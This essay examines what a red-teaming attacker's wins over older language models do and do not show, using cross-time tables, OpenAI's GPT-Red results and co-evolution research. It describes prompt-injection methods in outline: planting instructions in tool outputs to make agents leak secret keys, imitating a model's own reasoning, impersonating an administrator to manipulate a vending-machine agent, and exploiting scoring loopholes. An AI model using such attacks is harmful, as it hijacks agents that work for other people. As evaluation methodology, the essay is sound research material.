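# What it means when today's attacker defeats yesterday's defender

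## One result and the comparisons it needs

Automated red teaming uses one AI system to look for inputs that make another misbehave, so that its developer can fix the weakness before somebody exploits it. Developers train the attacking system against recent models and then often try it on older ones, which tend to lose badly. For instance, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red* that the system they trained at OpenAI "reliably breaks our past models up to GPT-5.5".

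Different histories can lead to a win like this, so the win alone doesn't show how much the attacking system has improved. The attackers may have improved steadily. The old model may have been so weak that almost any attack would have broken it. Or the two sides may have been cycling through the same strategies, in which case the newest attacker beats one old model but fails against another. Telling these histories apart takes a few more carefully chosen results.

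### The two sides and their scores

The attacker scores by causing a specified failure, and the defender scores by avoiding it. In red teaming, both are usually language models. The failure may be a harmful answer that the developer trained the defender to refuse. It may also be a prompt injection, in which text placed in the defender's input, such as a line in an email it reads, makes it follow someone other than its legitimate user or developer.

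A model changes throughout its training, and each copy that developers save along the way is a checkpoint. A frozen opponent is one that no longer learns while the other side trains or competes against it. In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself or against opponents that learn at the same time, so the task keeps changing for both sides.

The attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts or the share of test cases in which the attacker causes the failure, and people often confuse the two. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published contest between two attack methods with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The winner had 392 tries at each harmful request and counted a request as broken if at least one try worked, while the loser had a single try. If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least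 one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392 that is 0.98, so 392 tries will almost always break a request that resists 99% of single tries. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) uses both measures, giving the share of scenarios broken in one place and the average success per attempt in another. Rates are only worth comparing if the attackers had the same test cases, number of tries and definition of success.

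### The cross-time table

S(a,d) is the success rate of the attacker trained at date a against the defender trained at date d, where the training dates are numbered 1, 2, 3. These rates form a cross-time table, with attackers in the rows and defenders in the columns.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | S(1,1) | S(1,2) | S(1,3) |
| Attacker 2 | S(2,1) | S(2,2) | S(2,3) |
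| Attacker 3 | S(3,1) | S(3,2) | S(3,3) |

The result for today's attacker against yesterday's defender is S(3,1), the cell in the bottom left corner of the table. The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the results for attackers and defenders from the same time.

The idea is older than language models. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) describes a version that Cliff and Miller proposed in 1995 for simulated pursuers and evaders, in which the best individual of each generation competes against the best opponent of its own generation and of every earlier one. Biologists do something similar, called a time-shift experiment, with microbes, which many laboratories can freeze and revive.

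Each column of the table keeps the defender fixed and varies the attacker, so any difference within a column that is larger than the sampling noise must come from the attackers. Differences of that size within a row must come from the defenders, because the attacker is fixed. Finding out whether one side has changed therefore requires testing different versions of that side against the same opponent.

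The most common way of presenting a win over old models makes the wrong comparison. Suppose a developer announces that its new attacker succeeds 88 per cent of the time against last year's model and 50 per cent of the time against this year's. Because both figures come from the same attacker, they are evidence that this year's model is harder for that attacker to break, which may be very good news, but they don't show whether the attacker is better than the one before it.

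The diagonal is the easiest part to collect, since a self-play run produces it automatically, but it can't be used to answer either question because both sides change from each cell to the next. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of success against contemporaries "effectively meaningless" as a guide to progress. In *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, Koskella and Parr (2015) explain that such plots can look flat even while both sides adapt quickly, because each new adaptation on one side meets a counter-adaptation on the other. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders together on the security of software code. Attack success against the frozen initial defender rose from 0.19 to 0.37, while success against the current defender averaged 0.14 with no significant trend.

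Row and column comparisons also both assume that attacks are scored consistently. The judge that decides whether an attack worked is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, and the judge correctly counts a fraction t of the real successes and wrongly counts a fraction f of the failures as successes, the measured rate will on average be tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two defenders that each fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms for one defender and mostly misses for the other. Someone comparing defenders along a row would mistake that gap for an improvement in defence.

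### Three tables with the same win

The three tables below are invented. In all of them the newest attacker beats the oldest defender 88 per cent of the time.

| Cumulative improvement | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Attacker 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Here both sides improve by the same amount at every date. An attacker one date ahead of its defender wins 73 per cent of the time, and an attacker two dates ahead wins 88 per cent. Win rates rise down every column and fall from left to right across every row. People usually imagine this history when they hear that today's attacker has beaten yesterday's defender.

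| Weak old defender | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attacker 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this history no attacker does better than any other against any defender. The developer repaired something important between dates 1 and 2, and that repair accounts for every difference in the table. The newest attacker's 0.88 is a perfectly real result, but the oldest attacker would have got it too. (Someone who followed only the diagonal, which runs 0.88, 0.50, 0.50, would conclude that the attackers had been getting worse. That is also false.)

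| Cycle | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Attacker 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The cycle table is a softened game of rock-paper-scissors in which both sides lean towards rock at date 1, scissors at date 2 and paper at date 3. The attacker of date 3 beats the defender of date 1, as paper beats rock, and loses to the defender of date 2. Scissors can follow rock, even though it loses to rock, if the developer saves only every second step. When each side keeps switching to whatever beats the opponent's last habit, play goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so the saved steps are rock, scissors, paper.

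Cartlidge and Bullock ran the real game with two populations of 20 simulated players for 256 generations. With a simple encoding of the strategies, the populations completed the full cycle about once every 40 generations. Selection favoured players that did better against current opponents throughout, but the players got no better at the game.

Side by side, the tables differ in some comparisons and agree in others.

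| | Cumulative improvement | Weak old defender | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attacker, oldest defender | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Diagonal | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Down column 1 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.88 |
| Down column 2 | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 |
| Along row 3 | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.50 |
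| Average of each attacker | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

Cumulative improvement and the cycle have identical diagonals, so no number of contests between contemporaries could separate them. They also have the same first and last entries in column 1, where the oldest attacker scores 0.50 against the oldest defender and the newest attacker scores 0.88. Yet every attacker in the cycle averages 0.50 over the three defenders. A developer could run the old and new attackers on the same old defender, find a gain of 38 points, and have a new attacker that is no better overall. The cycle can be recognized from the middle attacker's 0.12 in column 1 and from column 2, where the newest attacker is the worst of the three.

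Tables from real experiments are rarely this clean. Of 22 plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, 8 showed smooth progress, 4 showed none and 10 were an irregular patchwork that could have come from untidy cycling or from random drift. None of the 22 had the regular bands of a textbook cycle.

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a full three-by-three table for search agents, which are language models that answer questions by searching for and reading documents. The attacker slips a forged document into the search results. The defender gets written descriptions of the attack strategies from the previous round and a warning to watch for them. The table gives the defender's accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attacker.

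| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 22 | 20 | 28 |
| Attacker 2 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Attacker 3 | 21 | 18 | 23 |

The diagonal (22, 21, 23) is flat, and Wang and colleagues warn that results from round to round mix changes in the attacker with changes in the defender. They point instead to the columns, and in each one the defender's accuracy is lower against attacker 3 than against attacker 1. But the margins are only 1, 2 and 5 points on a test of 100 questions, where a score near 20 per cent has a sampling error of about 4 points. Averaged over the three defenders, accuracy is 23.3 per cent against attacker 1 and 20.7 per cent against both attacker 2 and attacker 3. So the table supports a small gain for the attacker after the first round and none after the second.

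A separate experiment in the same paper provides stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues fixed the defender's knowledge at the start and let the attack strategies keep evolving against it for three rounds. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points between round 1 and round 3 in all six combinations of model and question set. This is a proper column comparison, although the attackers had been practising on the same defence used in the test.

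### What a baseline attacker adds

A result favours one explanation over another only to the extent that the result is more likely under the first. All three invented tables give S(3,1) = 0.88, so observing that value gives no reason to favour any of the three histories over the others.

A baseline attacker changes this. It is an attacker without the training under study, run against the same defenders for comparison. It could be an earlier checkpoint or the model from which the training started, as when Wallace and colleagues compared their attacker with GPT-5.5. Suppose the developer in the invented example runs attacker 1 against defender 1 ten times and succeeds five times. If the attempts are independent, that outcome is about 74 times as likely when the true rate is 0.50 as when it is 0.88, which nearly rules out the weak old defender as the explanation. It doesn't count against the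 cycle, where the rate for that pairing is also 0.50. The developer would need attacker 2 to test the cycle, and seven successes in ten attempts against defender 1 would favour cumulative improvement over the cycle by nearly 9,000 to 1.

Koskella and Parr met the problem of the weak opponent in a study of horse chestnut leaves. They sampled eight trees in each of four months of one season, and extracted bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Bacteria from September resisted the viruses of earlier months better than they resisted September's own viruses, which looks like evidence that the bacteria had evolved resistance. But the same pattern would appear if the early samples simply contained few viruses or none. So they held the July viruses fixed and tested bacteria from July as well as bacteria from September. The September bacteria resisted better, and a shortage of viruses in July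 cannot explain that, because both sets of bacteria faced the same July samples. (The bacteria are the defenders here, so July's bacteria serve as a baseline defender.)

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, applied the same logic to language models. An attacker and a defender trained against each other for twelve rounds, in three separate runs, but the evaluation used a frozen copy of the original defender. On 26 harmful requests, the untrained attacker's first-attempt success rate was 0.04 (one request) in one run and zero in the other two. The trained attackers reached 0.85, 0.58 and 0.77. The original defender was clearly not easy to beat, and since it never changed, the gain came from the attackers. Tava also tested the attackers at rounds 4 and 8. Their rates mostly climbed (0.35, then 0.58, then 0.77 in the third run), without the mid-training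 collapse seen in the invented cycle. These rates cover only one defender, though, and an attacker could improve steadily against it while getting worse against another.

Comparison with an untrained attacker sometimes shows that training explains little of a trained attacker's success. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) tests an untrained and a trained attacker against an untrained and a trained defender, the smallest possible cross-time table. It reports its results under a heading that self-play strengthens both roles. The results for attackers built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, support this, since they beat the untrained attacker by a significant margin at all six checkpoints. For attackers built on Alibaba's Qwen, the gain was significant at only one of three checkpoints on one set of harmful requests, and at none on the other. There is little sign that training accounts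 for any success the Qwen attackers had against the untrained defender.

A comparison with a baseline shows very little unless the baseline gets as many tries as the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a large study of 17 methods for getting models to answer harmful requests. On Meta's Llama 2 7B, the study's baseline, which put each of 160 unaltered requests to the model once, worked for 31 per cent of them. The best method, with about 50 tries per request, reached 88 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave the unaltered requests 50 tries as well, with the model set to answer more randomly, and got 83 per cent. This cut the best method's advantage from 57 points to about 5, and the remaining gap means little because the two teams used different judges.

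## The view that it shows a stronger and more general attacker

Teams that build self-play systems tend to read a new attacker's wins over old models as a sign of growing skill. When Wallace and colleagues sum up what GPT-Red can do, they put its success against OpenAI's past models next to two other results. It found more working attacks than human red-teamers, and its skill carried over to environments, defenders and harnesses outside its training. (A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and passes messages to and fro.)

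A stronger attacker breaks the same defenders more often than its predecessor did, and a more general attacker can also break defenders, or succeed at tasks, that it never practised on. OpenAI has decent evidence that the attacker is both stronger and more general, though very little of it comes from the wins over old models.

### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The run used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety run of its kind.

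Most of the practice tasks were ordinary jobs for an AI agent, such as searching the web, handling email or editing code, except that the attacker could rewrite part of what the agent was about to read. Each round of training had seven steps.

1. The training program picks an environment, made up of a conversation, a set of files and a defender model.
2. It picks the spot where the attack will go, usually the output of a tool such as a web search, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker also sees some of what a realistic adversary might know, like the user's last message.
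3. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the reaction and revises. It then submits one final version, and the program discards the trial conversations.
4. Automatic checks look for broken rules, such as an attack in a format that the tool could never have produced. An invalid attack earns the attacker nothing.
5. The program puts the attack in its spot and lets the defender carry on working.
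6. The attacker earns its reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns its reward for ignoring the malicious instructions and finishing the user's task.
7. The program updates both models in the light of their rewards.

The two rewards in step 6 usually aren't exact opposites, because a defender rewarded only for resisting the attack could win every round by refusing to do anything.

The live queries in step 3 make an attacker more dangerous even without any training. Wallace and colleagues showed this with a frozen attacker and a GPT-5-series defender. The attacker used its queries either to make unrelated attempts or to refine its attack after each response. More queries helped in both cases, but with the same number of queries the refining attacker broke more of the test cases, and its advantage was clearest when it had many. A fair baseline for GPT-Red therefore needs the same live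 access to the defender as well as the same number of tries.

Counting only submitted attacks can also understate how many attempts the attacker made. In one published example, GPT-Red ran at least 25 trials before submitting one attack. It wrote a short program that sent five variants of the attack to the defender five times each, then submitted a variant that had worked every time.

### Why it trained against many defenders

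In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on one narrow class of attack. An attacker that can already beat its only opponent gains little by trying anything else. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders helped, especially when the defenders resisted different kinds of attack. No single attack then worked on all of them, so the attacker did better by probing each defender for its particular weaknesses.

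Wallace and colleagues illustrate this with an early GPT-Red run against nine frozen defenders. At the end of training, they took the attacks that the attacker had found against one defender and replayed them on the other eight. (A replayed attack is a stored attack tried on another defender, whereas the attacker develops a live attack while querying the defender it is targeting.) The successful attacks didn't always transfer. The researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to inspect its opponents and tailor its attacks to them.

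This is a row comparison, because the attacks stay the same while the defender changes. It suggests that a general attacker need not produce general attacks. The attacker may not be general, though, because it had trained against all nine defenders. It may have learned how to study an opponent, or it may have learned nine tricks and when to use each one. Either would produce attacks that fail to transfer. A live attack on a tenth defender that the attacker had never met would help to show which it had learned.

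### The checkpoint table

The best evidence that self-play makes attackers stronger is a cross-time table from Wallace and colleagues, who tested saved copies of an attacker against earlier and later copies of the defender from self-play. In the task, a direct prompt injection, a developer gives the defender a rule, such as never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message to make the defender break it.

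They report that later attackers were "nearly monotonically better at breaking all defender checkpoints", meaning that success rates almost always rose down the columns. In the caption they are a little more guarded, calling later attackers "generally better at attacking prior models". This pattern counts against both weak old defenders and cycling as explanations, since the early attackers did poorly and later ones seldom did worse than those before them.

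The table also helps explain the training curve. During self-play, attack success against the current defender repeatedly rose and then dipped. Wallace and colleagues interpret each dip as the defender learning to resist one approach before the attacker moved on to another. This curve follows the table's diagonal, so it would look much the same if the attacker were rotating through a few old approaches. But blunt attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early, while more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, emerged only later. Along with the rising columns, this change is good evidence that attackers in these experiments were accumulating skill.

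Some cells in the table pair an attacker with a defender from later in training, which it had never played against. If success also rises in those cells, the attackers are gaining some generality too. That generality is limited, though, because the later defenders developed from ones the attacker had already played against.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker against a defender that didn't learn alongside it. These attackers did better mainly against the defender they had trained on, and worse against held-out defenders. They were also more likely to fall back on a single style of attack. This column comparison matters for the view because it suggests that attackers become more general by training against a defender that keeps changing. An attacker can get much better at beating one fixed target without getting better at attacking in general. Wallace and colleagues give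 no figures for this experiment and don't identify the held-out defenders, so it is hard to say how large the difference was.

Columns can also rise because of flaws in the scoring. The scoring program for the direct-injection tasks applies fixed rules, and attackers learned to exploit ambiguities in them. In one case the developer's rule banned symbols and pictograms, the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the program counted the answer as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such tricks as common. A loophole in the scoring works against every defender, old or new, so an attacker that gets better at finding loopholes will also score higher in every column. The published table doesn't separate these successes from real ones.

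The table is also more direct evidence for the training method than for the finished GPT-Red, the system that broke OpenAI's past models. It covers a single direct-injection task, and Wallace and colleagues present it with a set of controlled experiments that used a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender and a different starting model for the attacker.

### What was new in each test

A test of generality has to include something the attacker didn't train on. For GPT-Red, this could be the defender, the scenario (the task and the attacker's goal) or the harness. The published results vary a good deal in which of these differed from training.

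| Result | New defender? | New scenario? | New harness? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks past models up to GPT-5.5 | No | No | No | Row |
| Later attackers beat earlier ones in the checkpoint table | Partly: some defenders come from later in training | No, same kind of task | No | Column |
| Attacks moved among nine defenders | No | No | None, attacks replayed | Row |
| Stored attacks tried on other GPT versions | Yes, but without a full list | No | None, attacks replayed | Row |
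| Prompt-injection arena with GPT-5.1 | Not stated | Yes | No, same kind of query tool | Column |
| Ten data-theft tasks with GPT-5.4 mini | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Column |
| Office vending machine | Yes as an agent; underlying model not named | Yes | Yes | Neither |

The first line of the table is the result that resembles today's attacker defeating yesterday's defender, and it is the table's weakest evidence of generality. GPT-Red broke past models, up to and including GPT-5.5, that it had already trained against, often on the same kinds of task. OpenAI reports that it broke "nearly all" of the models it faced, including internal ones. This is useful to anyone still running GPT-5.5, and it shows that OpenAI's most robust models at the time had weaknesses that a determined search could find. It can't show how GPT-Red would do against a model it hadn't trained against.

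The replay test comes closer. Wallace and colleagues took a set of attacks from GPT-Red's training run and tried them on what they call "held-out GPT versions", including earlier models through GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. But the paper doesn't fully list the held-out versions or the defenders in the training collection, so it isn't clear whether a held-out version was a separate release or a close relative of a defender GPT-Red had trained against. The paper also doesn't give the success rates.

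### New scenarios

OpenAI varied the scenarios much more carefully than it varied the defender. The largest test used the scenarios from a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the material the agents read. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI removed the human-written attacks, had its own models write new ones, and used GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and the humans in 13 per cent, according to OpenAI's announcement.

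This is a column comparison, since every attacker faced the same model. But training explains only part of the gap between 13 and 84. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model that GPT-Red started from. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing anything on the defender, and considerably better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still. Access to the defender therefore accounts for much of the improvement from the humans to GPT-5.5 with queries, and only the further improvement to GPT-Red can come from its training.

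Access can greatly raise an attacker's success rate. Suppose that each attack had an independent 13 per cent chance of working in any scenario. An attacker that could test 13 attacks and submit one that worked would then succeed in 1 − 0.87^13, or about 84 per cent, of scenarios, with no more skill than the average human competitor. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so reaching that rate would take more tests in practice, but the example shows why the comparison with humans is a poor measure of what training achieved.

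The comparison with GPT-5.5 is much better. Here Wallace and colleagues did control for the number of calls to the defender, and at the same number of calls, GPT-Red broke more scenarios than GPT-5.5. (It also tended to make more calls.) GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, so the baseline is close to ideal, and the result is strong evidence that training made the attacker better at scenarios it hadn't seen.

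How general that improvement is depends on how GPT-Red won. An earlier version of the system found that text imitating a model's own reasoning succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time in some of OpenAI's direct-injection tests. If most of the 84 per cent came from one discovery like this, GPT-Red might do far less well against a model without that weakness. Wallace and colleagues observed a diverse range of attacks when they read GPT-Red's attempts, but a count of how many scenarios each kind of attack succeeded in would show more clearly how much the result depended on any one of them.

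Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. The competition scenarios couldn't test this, since they fixed the task, the goal and the place for the attack in advance. GPT-Red also had less practice in training with images, with attacks over several turns of conversation, and with getting models to answer harmful requests. The evidence that it is a general attacker comes mostly from written prompt injections.

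In a smaller test OpenAI changed the harness as well. GPT-Red attacked a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini in ten held-out scenarios, each time trying to steal data. It could choose which scenario to work on next and apply lessons from one to another, which its training harness didn't allow. The baseline, again GPT-5.5, used the same harness, and each attacker had three runs. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red solved harder ones and used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in its successful attacks.

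This is the broadest of the column comparisons, because both the scenarios and the harness were new, but the experiment is small. If the two attackers were equally good, all three GPT-Red runs would still finish ahead of all three GPT-5.5 runs by chance one time in 20. Every run used the same ten tasks, so more runs would only have shown how reliably GPT-Red wins on those ten.

GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent made by Andon Labs runs the machine, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation of it and three goals. It had to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine by posing as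 a trusted administrator.

The vending machine test is the closest of all the tests to what a real attacker would face, and the attack that worked in simulation also worked on the real machine. But OpenAI reports no other attacker's attempt on the machine. Posing as an administrator is an old idea, and GPT-5.5 or a patient office worker might have managed it too. The test fills only one cell of its column in the cross-time table, so it can't show whether training had made GPT-Red stronger.

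### From hard defenders to easy ones

The replay result provides the best argument for this view, though it looks unimpressive as a held-out test. GPT-Red's training included OpenAI's most robust models, and the attacks from that training worked even better on older, less robust ones. This suggests that attackers and defenders share something like a common scale of difficulty, so that an attacker able to beat hard defenders can also beat easy ones.

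In its simplest form, the idea is that every attacker has a strength x, every defender has a strength y, and only the gap between them matters:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x))

The invented table of cumulative improvement follows this formula, with both sides gaining one unit at each date. If real attackers and defenders followed it too, the same defenders would be hardest for every attacker, and an attacker that improved against one defender would improve against all of them.

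GPT-Red's stored attacks did best on the older models, as we would expect if there were a common scale. If each model had its own unrelated weaknesses, there would be no reason to expect this, and an attack that GPT-Red had fitted to one model would usually work less well on another, older or newer. Something similar happened to the attackers that Wallace and colleagues trained without a learning opponent, which did well against their own target and worse elsewhere.

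The replay test is still a row comparison, so the argument also depends on the column comparisons. In the checkpoint table, later attackers did better against nearly every defender, as expected if training moves an attacker up a single scale. The results on the ten data-theft tasks also fit this view. GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, which suggests that training had helped GPT-Red succeed at harder tasks without making it worse at easy ones. Together, these results make it reasonable to think that a GPT-Red victory over an old model reflects real skill, though the victory alone couldn't establish that.

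A success rate that is "nearly double" can reflect gaps of quite different sizes on this scale. A rise from 20 to 40 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 1.0 units between the two defenders, and a rise from 40 to 80 per cent to about 1.8. Without the underlying rates, we can't tell how far apart the old and new models are.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI had been training weaker precursors of GPT-Red for about six months and using their attacks to train its production models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement. Either way, the newer models in the replay test had been trained against this family of attackers, while most of the older ones had not. The newer models may therefore be harder for any attacker to break, or only for GPT-Red and its relatives. OpenAI could test this by replaying attacks from an unrelated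 source, such as another company's attacker, and checking whether the models rank in the same order.

The experiment with nine defenders is also hard to reconcile with a common scale. On a strict reading of the formula, an attack that worked on the hardest of the nine should have worked at least as well on the other eight. The formula can account for some failures, since an attack that beats an easy defender can fail against a hard one. But Wallace and colleagues take the failures as a sign of strategies "specific to different models", which a single number can't represent. The two findings are compatible if models differ both in overall strength and in their particular weaknesses. Successive GPT versions come from the same company and inherit much of their training, so differences in overall strength may matter more among them. Wallace and colleagues valued a varied set of training defenders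 because such models resist different kinds of attack, so particular weaknesses would matter more in that set.

### Later attackers

Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust GPT model to be a better training opponent for the next attacker, which should in turn help make the next model more robust. If so, OpenAI's newer attackers should already be stronger than GPT-Red. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the new model's training as a continuation of the GPT-Red approach and mentioned "our latest internal red-teaming attackers". For prompt injection, however, OpenAI reused the GPT-Red tests it had introduced with GPT-5.6, the first model it trained on the finished GPT-Red's attacks. Using the same tests makes it possible to compare defenders, but it provides no evidence that the attackers have improved since July.

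Those tests may not help much in measuring a successor to GPT-Red either. GPT-6 Astra resists 99.99 per cent of the direct attacks and 99.79 per cent of the indirect ones, so GPT-Red now scores close to zero. If a new attacker also scored close to zero, it would take an enormous number of attempts to tell which of the two was slightly better. OpenAI would learn more by running both attackers, with the same number of queries, on a model that neither had trained against and that GPT-Red can still sometimes break.

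## The view that it shows progress only against its own past

Researchers who breed competing programs were asking what a win over an old opponent means long before anyone trained language models to attack one another. In artificial evolution, a computer scores a population of programs on a task, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Co-evolution does this with two populations at once, such as robots that chase and robots that flee, so each robot's score depends on its opponents. Many researchers hoped for an arms race in which both sides would keep improving. They sometimes got one, but the robots that did best against past opponents weren't always the best overall. On this view, a win over old defenders is evidence only of progress against those defenders, and showing anything more requires a different test.

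### The Red Queen effect

In 1973 the biologist Leigh van Valen reported that, within each group of organisms, species died out at a constant rate. If useful adaptations simply accumulated, later species should have been better at surviving. Van Valen proposed that each species' improvements make life harder for the species around it, so all of them have to keep adapting just to keep their chances of survival from falling. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

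In experiments with competing robots, the Red Queen effect makes the diagonal of the cross-time table a poor guide to progress. If predators catch a quarter of the prey at both generation 100 and generation 1,000, both sides may have improved enormously, or neither may have improved. Researchers therefore had to look at the rest of the table.

### Tournaments between generations

Cliff and Miller's 1995 plots fill in the half of the table where each champion meets current and earlier opponents. Cartlidge and Bullock describe the two patterns that Cliff and Miller expected. If both sides improve steadily, the shading changes smoothly from the newest opponents to the oldest, because the oldest lose most heavily. If the two sides cycle regularly, diagonal bands appear, because a champion beats its most recent opponents, loses to those from a few generations earlier, and beats those from earlier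 still. But the plots don't show how a champion would do against later opponents.

Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, used a master tournament in which the best individual of each generation meets the best opponent of every generation, past and future, and is scored by its average result. The later opponents are new to it, so a good result against them is stronger evidence of progress than a good result against past ones. They aren't entirely new, though, because they descend from opponents it did meet and evolved to deal with its own descendants.

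A full tournament also takes 250,000 contests for a run of 500 generations. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, tested roughly every tenth champion instead, which cut the number to 2,500 and made the long-term patterns easier to see. They looked for champions that lost to opponents their own ancestors could beat, because such a loss means the arms race has broken down, at least for a while.

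Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, followed simulated robots that fought duels, using a method that needs less computation, the dominance tournament. The champion of the first generation starts a list, and a later champion joins only if it beats everyone already on it. In rock-paper-scissors, a list that starts with rock can add paper but then stops growing, because scissors loses to rock and rock loses to paper. A list that keeps growing therefore rules out the simplest kind of cycle. But it gives little information about the many champions left off the list, some of which may be able to beat the latest one on it.

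All three methods test only the best individual of each generation. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack object that the results then depend on how the researcher defines "best", and that the rest of the population could be failing unnoticed. They propose averaging the results of every individual against every opponent. With 100 individuals on each side, each cell of the table takes 10,000 contests, so they suggest testing only a sample of generations.

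A bigger problem is that every cell comes from the same run. Miconi and Channon think these methods are useful for tracking that run, but they warn that "it would be quite wrong to deduce anything from them about general progress".

### Local, historical and global progress

In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) argued that researchers were using "progress" to mean three different things. All three require a new individual to do better than its ancestor against the same opponents, but they differ in who those opponents are.

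To apply the definitions to attackers, let M(a,D) be the average success rate of attacker a against any set D of defenders. A new attacker has made progress on D if M(new,D) is greater than M(old,D).

- Progress is local if D contains only the current defenders.
- It is historical if D contains every defender that the run has produced so far.
- It is global if D contains every possible defender.

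The invented cycle table from earlier shows the difference between local and historical progress. Attacker 1 succeeds 12 per cent of the time against defender 3, the current one, and attacker 3 succeeds 50 per cent of the time, which is a large local gain. But both attackers average 50 per cent over all three defenders, so there has been no historical progress.

None of these definitions requires the new attacker to beat the old defenders. An attacker that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has made progress if its ancestor succeeded only 10 per cent of the time against the same defenders, even though it still usually loses. A win over yesterday's defender is also not enough to show historical progress, since yesterday's attacker might have done equally well.

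Miconi also explains why a direct contest between two individuals can't show which is better. If one player beats everyone except Z, and Z loses to everyone except that player, Z wins their contest, but few people would call Z the stronger player. Averaging results over many opponents avoids this problem. Pareto dominance is a stricter standard, which requires the new individual to do at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. It often leaves most individuals unranked, because each can beat somebody the other can't.

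Selection rewards local progress directly. Researchers can make it also reward historical progress by testing every new individual against an archive of past opponents. They can't do the same for global progress, because they would need opponents that nobody has found yet.

Historical progress does not always bring global progress, though early researchers often assumed it would. Suppose there are ten possible defenders, and a run has produced three of them so far. The new attacker beats all three, but only one of the other seven. The attacker it replaced beats two of the three and six of the other seven. The new attacker therefore beats more of the defenders produced so far, 3 to 2, but fewer of all ten, 4 to 8. Miconi credits Sevan Ficici with proving that this can happen whenever researchers rank individuals by average score, even if they never discard an opponent.

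Ficici found a guarantee for a different goal, the Nash equilibrium. This is a strategy that scores at least as well against itself as any other strategy scores against it. It usually has to be a mixture, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. If researchers keep every opponent and look for the equilibrium among them, they will never find that a solution they replaced was better than the new one. But they have to keep testing old and new individuals against the whole archive, which soon becomes too much work. Miconi doubts that many researchers will give up the simplicity of an average score.

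### Robots that went round in circles

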